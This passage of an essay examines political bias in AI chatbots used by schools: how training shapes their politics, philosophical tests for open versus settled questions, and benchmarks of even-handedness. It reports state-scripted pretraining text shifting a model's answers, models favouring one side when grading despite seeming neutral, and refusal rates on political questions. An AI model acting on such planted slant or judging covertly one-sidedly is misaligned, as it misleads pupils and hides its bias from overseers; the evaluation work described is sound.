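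### Who controls each stage

These effects can't be ranked, because each study used its own scale and most used different models. Changes at one stage don't simply erase the effects of earlier stages. Llama 2's answers stayed more favourable to China's government after a round of post-training in English, and DPO moved a model much further when the preference pairs agreed with the examples it had already been trained on. If a supplier adds an instruction about neutrality, the model's existing tendencies may still return when a pupil changes the subject or the language.

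A school has a better chance of getting the system prompt changed than any other part of the process, but the published measurements are weakest there. A school can most easily test the parts its pupils use.

| What changes | Size of effect shown | Who controls it | Can a school inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | After 6,400 scripted articles, Llama 2 gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time in Chinese | The developer, and indirectly whoever fills the web, including governments | Rarely, because most developers keep their corpora private |
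| Example answers | Neutral answers on immigration up 38 points in one small model | The developer | Rarely |
| Preference training | From almost nothing to 53 points on immigration, depending on the pairs and the method | The developer, its raters and its engineers | Rarely |
| Written principles | No separate figure for Claude's traits | The developer, though suppliers can depart from them | Yes, but reading them doesn't show whether the model follows them |
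| System prompt | "Substantial", according to Anthropic, with no figure | The supplier, or the developer on its own products | Only if the supplier agrees to show it |
| Language of the question | GPT-3.5's Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 75.3% of human comparisons | The pupil, unless the tool translates | Yes, by asking in both languages |
| Vocabulary of the question | Reversed the side supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones | The pupil, or the teacher who writes the worksheet | Yes, by rewording questions and reading the tool's records |
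| What the tool knows about the pupil | Answers moved towards the user's stated politics | The pupil and the supplier | Partly, by testing with invented profiles |

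## Which questions a school should treat as open

Suppose a school tests its chatbot and finds that it sets out both sides on abortion but gives a single answer on climate change and on same-sex marriage. A religious parent may call the answer on same-sex marriage biased, while a gay parent may be relieved by it. More testing won't show which parent is right, because they disagree about whether the question has more than one acceptable answer.

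A school may teach a settled question as having a known answer, but on an open question it should present rival answers without endorsing one. Philosophers of education have argued for over fifty years about how to tell the two apart, mostly with human teachers in mind. They call teaching "directive" when the teacher tries to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and "non-directive" when the teacher only wants pupils to understand it.

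### Going by whether people disagree

Charles Bailey suggested in 1971 that a question is open whenever people actually disagree about it. Later writers named this the behavioural criterion, and Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, reviews it along with its rivals. The argument for it might go:

1. A school serves families who disagree with each other, and it isn't entitled to overrule any of them.
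2. Teaching one side of a dispute as correct overrules the families on the other side.
3. So a school should teach as open whatever people disagree about.

Under this rule, a school would have to treat whether the Holocaust happened as an open question, because some people deny it. Bertucio mentions a 2014 case in California in which 13- and 14-year-olds had to consider whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda for political and financial gain. A supplier might still like the rule, because it could sort questions using an opinion poll and nobody would have to judge who is right.

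A defender could require some minimum number of dissenters. John Petrovic, introducing a special issue of Thresholds in Education (2016), asks what that number would be. A threshold high enough to exclude Holocaust denial would probably still leave evolution open in the United States, where tens of millions of people reject it. The philosopher Michael Hand objects to counting people at all. In a passage Bertucio quotes, Hand argues that a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree tells pupils that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief". The first premise also looks too strong, since a school overrules some families whenever it marks a creationist answer wrong in a biology test.

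### Going by what reason allows

In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed a stricter test, now called the epistemic criterion. A question is open if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Dearden used "reason" to mean the knowledge, standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far. A question can therefore close, as some questions about the far side of the moon did once people could observe it.

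Hand defended this criterion in 2008, and Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, finds two separate arguments in Hand's work. One covers questions that the evidence decides:

1. The central aim of education is to make pupils able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. If a teacher stays neutral when the evidence is decisive, pupils will conclude that evidence doesn't decide what to believe.
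3. So a teacher should teach as true whatever decisive evidence supports.

The other covers questions that it doesn't:

1. Where the evidence isn't decisive, a teacher who wants pupils to believe one answer has to do more than present the evidence.
2. Doing more means using non-rational persuasion, which is indoctrination.
3. So a teacher should leave these questions open.

Warnick and Smith (2014) reject the second premise of the argument about decisive evidence. When a maths teacher sets a problem and withholds the answer, pupils assume the teacher wants them to find it, not that there is no answer. Tillson accepts this objection and raises another against the argument about indoctrination. Reasons can be good enough to make a belief reasonable without making it unreasonable to disagree, so a teacher could honestly persuade a pupil of that belief.

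Tillson still keeps the criterion for what he calls momentous claims, those where being wrong has serious consequences. If only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, and a patient with lung cancer asked why nobody had told him, "You never asked" would be a terrible answer. People who know such things have a duty to pass them on. Teachers can't be experts in everything, so they should rely on agreement among the relevant experts. This argument is a better foundation than Hand's because it doesn't depend on guessing what pupils infer from a teacher's silence. It also covers much of what pupils might ask a chatbot about vaccines, drugs or climate change.

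A deeper problem is who judges what is contrary to reason. The philosopher David Archard pointed out that sincere, careful people may never agree on which reasons are good. Bertucio goes further, drawing on Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern moral debate has no shared starting points. If so, "contrary to reason" just means contrary to what most educators, or the loudest ones, think, and the epistemic criterion becomes the behavioural one. Dearden also asked whether a vote, a panel of experts or whoever had the power should decide, but he was reassured that people mostly agree on which questions are controversial.

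Hand replies that conscientious people have reached rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including on which moral reasons are good. Hand still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2026). The reply works well for slavery but badly for abortion. Even so, Archard's objection does little to weaken the criterion on abortion, because the epistemic criterion already treats a question as open if careful people keep disagreeing about the reasons. The difficult cases are those in which one side thinks the other has run out of reasonable arguments and the other side disagrees.

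### Going by public values, or by live politics

Petrovic describes a political criterion, under which a question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy don't entail an answer. In steps:

1. A liberal state depends on some shared values, such as equal citizenship and freedom of conscience.
2. Public schools may teach those values, because people with very different beliefs need them in order to live together.
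3. So a school may teach whatever answers those values entail, and should leave other questions open.

This would let a school teach that women should have the vote without first refuting every opposing view. Critics reply that liberal values are in dispute. Bertucio treats liberalism as one set of assumptions among several, with no special authority over what pupils hear. Hand considers it a form of coercion, perhaps a politically legitimate one, that conflicts with pupils' autonomy. A defender can answer that every school relies on some values, and that liberal values at least have public arguments that pupils can examine.

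The political criterion doesn't help with facts, though, since public values don't entail facts such as the age of the Earth. Some liberals would limit even well-supported teaching to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this position either has absurd consequences or is undermined by attempts to avoid them.

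Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied American high school teachers, have a different test with a confusingly similar name, the "politically authentic" criterion. In *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, they explain that a question is open if it has reached ballots, courts, party platforms or legislatures, so a fringe theory doesn't qualify just because someone believes it. They reason that civic education should prepare pupils for the decisions their society is making, and those are the places where it makes them.

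But *Engaging controversy in the classroom* (2021), a history teacher's blog post about the book, notes that a claim stays politically open as long as enough people to carry an election dispute it, however conclusive the evidence. In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, Hess responds by separating empirical questions from policy questions. For example, whether humans are changing the climate is a settled empirical question, but what to do about it is an open policy question. This distinction is sensible, but it uses the epistemic criterion for facts and keeps the political one for decisions.

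Hess and McAvoy also describe questions "in the tip", which are moving between open and settled. Their example in 2015 was whether same-sex marriage should be legal. Several teachers in their study already taught that question as closed and regarded opposition to same-sex marriage as morally equivalent to racism. Settled questions can also reopen. Hess told Kappan that Americans were again debating questions they had thought were settled.

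### Eight questions under four tests

The table applies all four criteria to questions a pupil might ask. Some entries are judgement calls, especially in the last column, where the answer depends on the country.

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Public values | Politically authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans warming the climate? | Open | Settled | No guidance | Open where a major party disputes it |
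| Did humans evolve from earlier species? | Open | Settled | No guidance | Open where politicians or courts still argue about teaching it |
| Did the Holocaust happen? | Open, because some people deny it | Settled | No guidance | Settled in most democracies |
| Should abortion be legal? | Open | Open | Open, since both sides appeal to public values | Open in the United States, less so in some countries |
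| Should immigration be lower? | Open | Open | Open, though they rule out some policies, such as choosing migrants by race | Open |
| Should same-sex couples be able to marry? | Open | Probably settled on Hand's view, but critics disagree | Probably settled in favour | Moving towards settled in the United States in 2015, but not everywhere |
| Does God exist? | Open | Open | Open | Not a political decision |
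| Did Chinese troops kill protesters in Beijing in 1989? | Can look settled or open, depending on who is free to speak | Settled, though the number of deaths is open | No guidance | Kept out of public politics in China |

Immigration is the only topic that counts as open under every criterion with little dispute. Abortion comes close, but it includes factual questions that aren't open. For instance, the major medical bodies that have reviewed the evidence say abortion doesn't cause breast cancer. A tool that treats the whole subject as a matter of opinion would wrongly present that question as open.

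On global warming and evolution, the epistemic criterion is clearly the better guide. Polls can measure how many people reject a finding but not whether the finding is true. A school can still explain why people reject the finding, which matters in a politics lesson, without suggesting that the evidence is evenly balanced.

China's censorship of the 1989 killings shows a different weakness in tests that depend on what people say in public. Where a government censors discussion, few people publicly dispute the official account and no party can put the subject on its platform, so a school could mistake silence for agreement. Evidence gathered outside China doesn't have this problem. Waight and colleagues showed that government-scripted text can change a model's answers, which makes censorship a practical risk for chatbots.

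Same-sex marriage is the hardest case. According to Petrovic, Hand thinks there are no reasonable arguments against homosexuality. Hand (2013) argues in *Framing Classroom Discussion of Same‐Sex Marriage* that the case for allowing it depends on an ethical claim about the value of same-sex relationships. If Hand is right on both points, the question is probably settled. Bertucio replies that for opponents, declaring it settled is just another move in the dispute. Opponents were more than a tiny minority when the US Supreme Court ruled on the issue in 2015. Woodly reports in *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* that 51% of respondents to a large American survey that year thought same-sex relationships were wrong at least some of the time.

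It helps to divide this question as Hess divides the climate one. In a country that allows same-sex marriage, a school can teach the law as a fact and insist that pupils with two mothers get the same respect as anyone else. Whether a same-sex marriage is right in the eyes of God is a religious question, and a public school has no good basis for treating it as settled. A third question is whether the law should change. A school could reasonably treat this as open for as long as people with serious arguments want it changed, but doing so will be harder on a pupil whose parents' marriage is the topic than on the others.

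Whether a school should treat the existence of God as an open question may depend on the type of school. Tillson notes that some philosophers would let a faith school teach its religion as true while a non-denominational school stays neutral. Under the epistemic criterion, both schools should leave the question open, since reasonable people hold both views. Many parents who chose a Catholic school would reject that. Cooling (2014), in *The Epistemic Criterion*, objects to using this criterion as the only test of what is controversial, and a second test seems most needed for religion.

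### False balance, and closing a question too early

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance partly to journalists' wish to present both sides and let the audience decide. In one of its examples, the writer accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it's OK for others to keep questioning it. The paper also cites research suggesting that a false claim can sway people even when it appears with a fact-check.

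Tillson thinks merely raising a question can do harm. Asking a class whether vaccines cause autism suggests a doubt that experts no longer have, so he would raise it only if pupils already believed the claim or were likely to. A teacher can follow that advice by not mentioning the subject, but a chatbot can't because the pupil brings it up.

The opposite mistake is to close a question too early. In the early twentieth century, many American states sterilised people by law, with the support of respected scientists. A school that followed educated opinion might have taught that policy as settled. Closing a question too early can also be harder to spot than false balance. The history teacher's blog describes a teacher, Joel Kushner, who asked students to debate whether American interrogators should use torture, then realised that the materials he chose had steered them towards no. Hess and McAvoy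 thought he was wrong to steer a discussion he had presented as open. A chatbot could do the same by giving each side a paragraph but putting the better arguments in one.

In *Debating Same-Sex Marriage*, Phillips and Yi argue for waiting on democratic grounds, because people who lose a political argument can accept the result more easily if they have had their say. Something similar is probably true of pupils from religious families, who may stop trusting a school and its chatbot if neither presents their family's view fairly.

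A school can wrongly treat a settled question as open or an open question as settled, and which mistake is worse depends on the question. On vaccines, false balance could harm a child's health, so a school should lean towards following the experts. Moral questions have no comparable body of experts, and wrongly treating one as settled stops pupils from working it out for themselves, so whoever wants to call it settled should have to justify that.

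Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive teaching", which makes it matter less whether a school classes a question as open or settled. The teacher says which position seems most reasonable and why, then asks pupils to think carefully about why it might be wrong. It seems a chatbot could do this easily, but Tillson objects that if a teacher treats every question this way, pupils will be as confident about how the dinosaurs died as about whether they existed. Gregory (2014), in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, doubts that any of the usual ways of directing pupils to a conclusion, including this one, are good at persuading them rationally, and prefers to direct how they reason. Tillson thinks that asks too much of classes on technical subjects, because pupils who doubt special relativity after discussing it probably haven't understood it.

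Hess and McAvoy provide some evidence about what happens when teachers share their opinions. They found no sign that classes moved towards their teacher's politics, and about 77% of students didn't expect to adopt the teacher's view. The other 23% were more likely to come from poorer families and to know less about politics. The students in the study were mostly 17 or 18 and knew their teacher, so the findings offer only weak reassurance about an 11-year-old using a chatbot.

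Hand's definitions are also hard to apply to chatbots. He distinguishes directive from non-directive teaching by what the teacher intends, and replied to Warnick and Smith that a teacher either intends to persuade or doesn't. It's unclear whether a chatbot intends anything. Tillson had already objected that a definition based on intention doesn't specify which actions to avoid. He looks at behaviour instead, such as marking an answer wrong, saying "that's right", or challenging one pupil's comment but not another's. A school can look for all of these in a chatbot's transcripts.

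### What changes when a model does the sorting

Developers give their models some guidance on which questions to leave open, and it resembles the philosophers' criteria. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". This is close to Dearden's test, with the model judging which issues qualify. OpenAI's default of objectivity applies especially to topics with "competing political, cultural, or ideological viewpoints", which is closer to Bailey's test and, read literally, would include evolution.

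A model sorts questions by patterns it learned in training, and the results don't follow any of the criteria very closely. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked nine models about 107 disputed American issues, using neutral wording and requiring a choice between two positions. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. On 21 issues, including school book bans and whether golf is a sport, every model that answered the full set was this one-sided. These models all agreed every time that AI is good for society, a question a civics teacher might want pupils to argue about.

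The models also differed in which questions they left open. Their usual answers on compulsory school uniforms varied a lot. All but one consistently called Ronald Reagan an effective president, while Claude Opus 4's answers split evenly. Opus 4 also declined to choose in 37.8% of its answers on legalising abortion and 83.3% on gun control. These models are now old, and the forced choice makes them look more one-sided than they would be in conversation. But if two schools use different models, a question could still be open in one and closed in the other without either school having decided that.

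*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found balanced reasoning in at most 11% of answers for any combination of topic and model, and in none for most combinations. Abortion and LGBT rights were the clear exceptions. The paper suggests that developers may have hard-coded this caution, though its results can't show that. The score for balance also can't show whether the balance is appropriate. Some of it is false balance if Hand is right about homosexuality, but it is what a fair tool should do if Bertucio is right.

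A model may also treat the same question as open in one task and settled in another. When Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments to the prompt, Claude refused far less often, even when the arguments were balanced. So a pupil who pastes in one article from each side may get a verdict that the question alone wouldn't have produced. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested four models on issues without a clear consensus and found that they tended to favour their preferred side when judging or debating, even if they stayed neutral when answering directly. A tool could therefore treat abortion as open in conversation but as settled when marking an essay, where a pupil has more to lose.

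Models may be better at treating settled questions as settled, at least over a short exchange. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) had users express doubts about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small open models. None shifted to false balance on climate. Llama used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical, though its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. Over five increasingly conspiratorial messages about climate, its statements of fact became weaker while its rebuttals became stronger. Cheon mostly measured this by counting certain kinds of phrases, and commercial tools use larger models. Still, a school that tests only single questions could miss this kind of drift.

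One model also has to work in places that disagree about which questions are settled. The Netherlands has allowed same-sex marriage since 2001, while many countries still treat gay sex as a crime. A supplier can add local instructions, but without them the tool will probably treat questions as open or settled according to the view most common in its mostly English training text. If a court ruling or an election settles or reopens a question after the training text was collected, the model may go on treating it as it was before.

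A pupil may not notice any of this. When a teacher calls something settled, someone in the class can object, and the others hear the objection. A chatbot's answer on same-sex marriage can sound as sure as its answer on evolution, and the tone doesn't show that the answer on evolution rests on evidence while the answer on marriage rests on law or a choice made in training. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that people take fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs.

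A tool could tell pupils when it treats a question as settled and why. GPT-5.1 favoured this kind of labelling in Autenrieth's study, but choosing it in a test doesn't show that the model labels its own answers this way. The label would need to give a specific reason, such as "climate scientists agree on this" or "this is the law here", so that pupils can look up the evidence in the first case and still ask whether the law should change in the second.

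## What neutrality could mean, and how it is measured

A school that treats immigration as an open question will probably want its chatbot to be neutral about it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others. That definition is too general for a supplier to build a tool from. The tool could say nothing, give each side the same space, help each side equally well, write something both sides accept as fair, or chair a discussion and leave the conclusions to the pupils. All of these are neutral in some sense, but they lead to different replies.

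### Five neutral replies to one question

Say a 15-year-old types "Should our country let in fewer immigrants?"

Fisher and colleagues distinguish silence, where the model replies that it doesn't discuss political questions, from avoidance, where it offers a related fact instead, such as how many people immigrated last year. Silence is easy to check, but the pupil learns nothing, and a tool that refuses one side's questions more often than the other's isn't neutral. Avoidance can also imply a view. In their example, someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, which may sound like an endorsement. Last year's immigration figure could similarly sound like the normal level.

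If neutrality means giving each side equal space, an answer about immigration might give the pupil a hundred words on housing, wages and integration, then a hundred on labour shortages, refugees and divided families. Anyone can check this by counting the words. But a strong argument and a weak one can be the same length, and splitting the answer between two sides leaves out people who want fewer migrants of one kind and more of another.

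Even-handedness means giving requests from opposing political sides the same depth, engagement and quality of help. If one pupil asks for a speech in favour of cutting immigration and a classmate asks for a speech against it, both speeches should be equally good, though each may be completely one-sided. For the 15-year-old's question, even-handedness only requires that someone who asks whether the country should let in more immigrants gets an equally thorough reply.

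Under equal approval, the pupil gets the reply that the most people on each side would call fair to their side, with both sides approving at the same rate. It might look like the equal-space reply, but the details would differ. People who want lower immigration may care less about the word count than about having their worries described without any hint that they are racist. To find this reply, a supplier has to ask people, or at least predict what they would say.

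Neutral procedure comes from classroom teaching. Lawrence Stenhouse, who directed the Humanities Curriculum Project in England from 1967, wanted teachers to act as impartial chairs when adolescents discussed controversial issues. The chair brings in evidence such as articles, photographs and statistics, asks questions, protects minority opinions and insists on decent reasoning, but doesn't promote a view or push the class towards agreement. A chatbot built this way would ask the 15-year-old what they think and why, produce a document that challenges that view, and ask how someone who disagreed might reply. This is probably the most educational of the five approaches and the most frustrating for a pupil trying to finish homework. It transfers imperfectly to a chatbot because a pupil working alone has no classmates to disagree with, so the tool has to choose which objections to raise.

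None of these stops a tool from changing what pupils think. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure and of aim from neutrality of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought neutrality of effect was impossible, partly because educational institutions inevitably influence the social climate.

A developer could train a chatbot so that conversations with it leave people's voting intentions unchanged. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues against this, because the chatbot might learn to hide good evidence from anyone who was about to change their mind. That would make it a poor classroom tool, since learning sometimes changes a pupil's mind. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with several models raised people's intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage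 points. In Stray's view, whether this was bias depends on whether good or misleading arguments persuaded them.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is out of reach, whichever reply the tool gives. Their main argument is roughly:

1. A neutral response favours no political viewpoint over any other.
2. A response that takes a position favours that position, even if the position is a moderate one.
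3. A response that takes no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. The ideal of neutrality itself favours people who value tolerance and civility.
5. So no response is neutral.

They also argue on technical grounds that even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer. People with opinions wrote its training text and rated its answers, and its word choice is partly random.

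The third premise makes effects the test of neutrality. That test makes sense for a country that stands aside while a strong neighbour invades a weak one, but it's hard to see which side gains when a chatbot declines to answer one homework question. The second premise doesn't obviously cover a reply that reports several positions and adopts none. The fourth seems correct, but it wouldn't trouble most schools, which already teach tolerance. Fisher and colleagues themselves mention a view on which one limited kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept such values. So the argument rules out neutrality of effect and neutrality towards every outlook, but it is weaker against the limited kinds a school is likely to ask for.

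They respond that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", a phrase from the philosopher Joseph Raz, so developers can approximate it. They propose eight ways to do so. A model could refuse to answer, avoid the issue, present every reasonable viewpoint, or label its own slant. A whole system could treat all users alike, mirror each user's leanings, or come with a published account of its biases. Society could also rely on many systems with different slants. Mirroring suits a school badly because it would repeat each pupil's existing politics back to them. Relying on many systems also suits a school badly, because a school usually supplies only one.

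I think the trouble with the reply about degrees is that the five meanings don't share a scale.

A tool that refuses every political question is neutral by staying silent, but it doesn't help anyone with those questions. Another tool might write excellent one-sided speeches for any side a user asks for, which is very even-handed even though none of the speeches includes the opposing view. A supplier that claims its tool is "more neutral" than a rival's therefore has to say in which sense.

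### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated test of even-handedness, with the details in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. It works like this:

1. The testers take 150 topics from American politics and write requests from two opposing sides for each of nine kinds of task, such as a persuasive essay, an analysis of the evidence or a funny story. That makes 1,350 pairs.
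2. The model responds to both requests in a pair.
3. A second model, the grader, compares the responses and assigns a probability to each of three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or they are similarly helpful.
4. If "similarly helpful" gets a probability above 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed.
5. The score is the percentage of pairs that count.

A pair passes if the grader's probabilities are 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.55 for "similar". It fails at 0.26, 0.25 and 0.49, even though the grader gives A and B almost equal probabilities. The score also doesn't show which side did better. A model that scores 95% has failed about 68 pairs, and those failures could be split evenly or all favour the left.

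The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test. These were the results:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so schools can't rely on the table to decide what to buy now. Even at the time, the top four models' scores were too close to rank them. GPT-5 may have lost some points because it ran without a system prompt.

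Anthropic also counted how often responses acknowledged the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. So a model can be even-handed about 95% of the time while most of its responses give the other side little or no acknowledgment. That's reasonable when someone has asked for a persuasive essay, but a parent who hears "95% even-handed" probably imagines something else. Anthropic scored refusals separately, presumably because two refusals are equally unhelpful and could otherwise count as even-handed. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

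Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs were even-handed. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this kind of luck, was 0.55 for the two graders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. And models can agree with each other because they share a blind spot.

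In an appendix, Anthropic reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response only remarked that the issue was complex and people see it differently. Claude failed such pairs for not engaging with the request, which in effect made equal help a condition of even-handedness.

### OpenAI's five axes

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had set out a different test. It judges each response against a standard of objectivity, rather than comparing two responses as Anthropic's test does, and checks whether responses stay objective as the questions become more slanted.

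The testers chose 100 topics and wrote five questions on each, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative, about 500 in all. On immigration, the liberal extreme complains of "racist border militarization" and the conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The model answers each question, and a grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
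- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for just one
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The grader then gives an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, with more on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

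This is closer to what happens when pupils put their own assumptions into a question. It's less useful for a debate exercise, where a pupil who wants a one-sided speech should get a good one.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, up to one in a hundred of those political responses could be biased. The rate among political responses is more relevant to a class discussing immigration.

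Some conservatives thought the definition of bias was too narrow. MRC Free Speech America (2025) objected that its own researchers had got biased answers from entirely neutral wording. One prompt asked whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown, and requested a one-word answer followed by an explanation. A one-word answer to that question can't be balanced, so the prompt mostly tests whether the model will decline to choose, though pupils do ask questions like this.

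### Asking both sides

Stray proposes that people, rather than a model, judge the answers. For a controversial question, researchers would show each candidate answer to people on every side and ask whether it fairly represents their view along with the others, not whether they agree with it. The best answer has "maximum equal approval", meaning that the same share of each side approves of it and that share is as high as possible.

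Imagine three answers to the 15-year-old's question about immigration, with invented figures:

| Answer | Approval among people who want less immigration | Approval among people who don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| B | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A and B have the same average, so a developer who pooled everyone's ratings couldn't choose between them. B is better under maximum equal approval because 55% is the highest level of approval that both sides reach on the same response, while A satisfies one side at the other's expense.

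The two sides approve of C at the same rate, so ranking answers strictly by equality of approval would put C above A, even though both sides find A more acceptable. It seems better to rank answers by the approval rate of the less satisfied side. B still comes first, but A (40%) then comes ahead of C (30%).

Stray bases the method on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, not on the views being equally good. This is a good answer to parents who say that their opponents' arguments don't deserve equal treatment. The method also directly tests something Anthropic says it wants, which is for Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Anthropic's grader can only estimate this, whereas Stray would ask people on each side whether Claude had done so.

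To measure neutrality this way, someone has to survey people about each answer, or build a model that predicts their judgements. On bitterly disputed subjects, even the best answer may please few people. Stray suggests that an answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side, partly because partisans tend to see even careful reporting as hostile. Someone also has to decide who the sides are, and Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. On immigration, a school would have to decide whether to count recent immigrants as a separate side, and whether to do the same for people who want no immigration at all.

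### Newer scores and outside tests

The scores Anthropic reports for its models have risen since 2025. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Much of the gain came from requests for funny stories and for persuasion, of which only persuasion is likely to matter much in a classroom. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

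The figures measured without a system prompt are more useful for schools. Anthropic's chat service is for adults only, so pupils normally use Claude through a supplier's product, and the supplier's system prompt may not include Anthropic's instructions about politics.

In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, ran its own 36 pairs of mirror prompts through Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a grader from another company judged between 34 and 36 of them even-handed. That result fits a score of 99%, but also a lower one. A model that was even-handed 90% of the time would pass at least 34 of the 36 pairs in about 29% of attempts.

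A test for the Washington Post gave a very different impression. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put political questions designed by university researchers to several models and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to AInauten's summary (2026), published under the same title, answers could be no longer than 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% and only left-leaning arguments in 43%, as The Decoder reported. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones.

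Within a few months, Claude models scored about 95% on one test of political fairness and 57% on another. The versions differed slightly, but the main reason for the gap is surely that the tests measure different things. Anthropic's measures whether each side gets equally good help when a user asks for it, while the Post's measures whether both sides get space when the user has asked for neither. The Post's test is closer to what a pupil sees after typing a plain question, but its word limit makes balance harder than it would be in answers to most pupils. Gemini's result shows that 30 words can still hold two arguments.

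In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Swedish before Sweden's September election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and letters, and asked for neutral, supportive and opposing versions of each text. This produced about 148,000 texts, which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted by the side they took. The researchers hadn't yet finished checking its labels against human ones.

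When requests were neutral, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts supporting the proposal on 50. Grok also differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. For instance, on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), while the other five averaged −0.03.

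The researchers then measured how far each model's positions were from those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as the models being near the centre of Swedish politics, but the similar distances could also mean that the models have hardly any political views. The parties' positions on each proposal were always −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the measured distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, fall in that range.

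More worrying for schools, the Swedish figures suggest that models tend to support whatever the request mentions. The five models other than Grok leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals would move the law in opposite directions. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals, though that may partly reflect which proposals the researchers chose. A pupil who asks for an essay on cutting immigration and one who asks for an essay on raising it could both get encouragement, and a test that averaged the two would find no bias.

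Danish researchers tested models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral in February and March 2026. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

### What the measures miss

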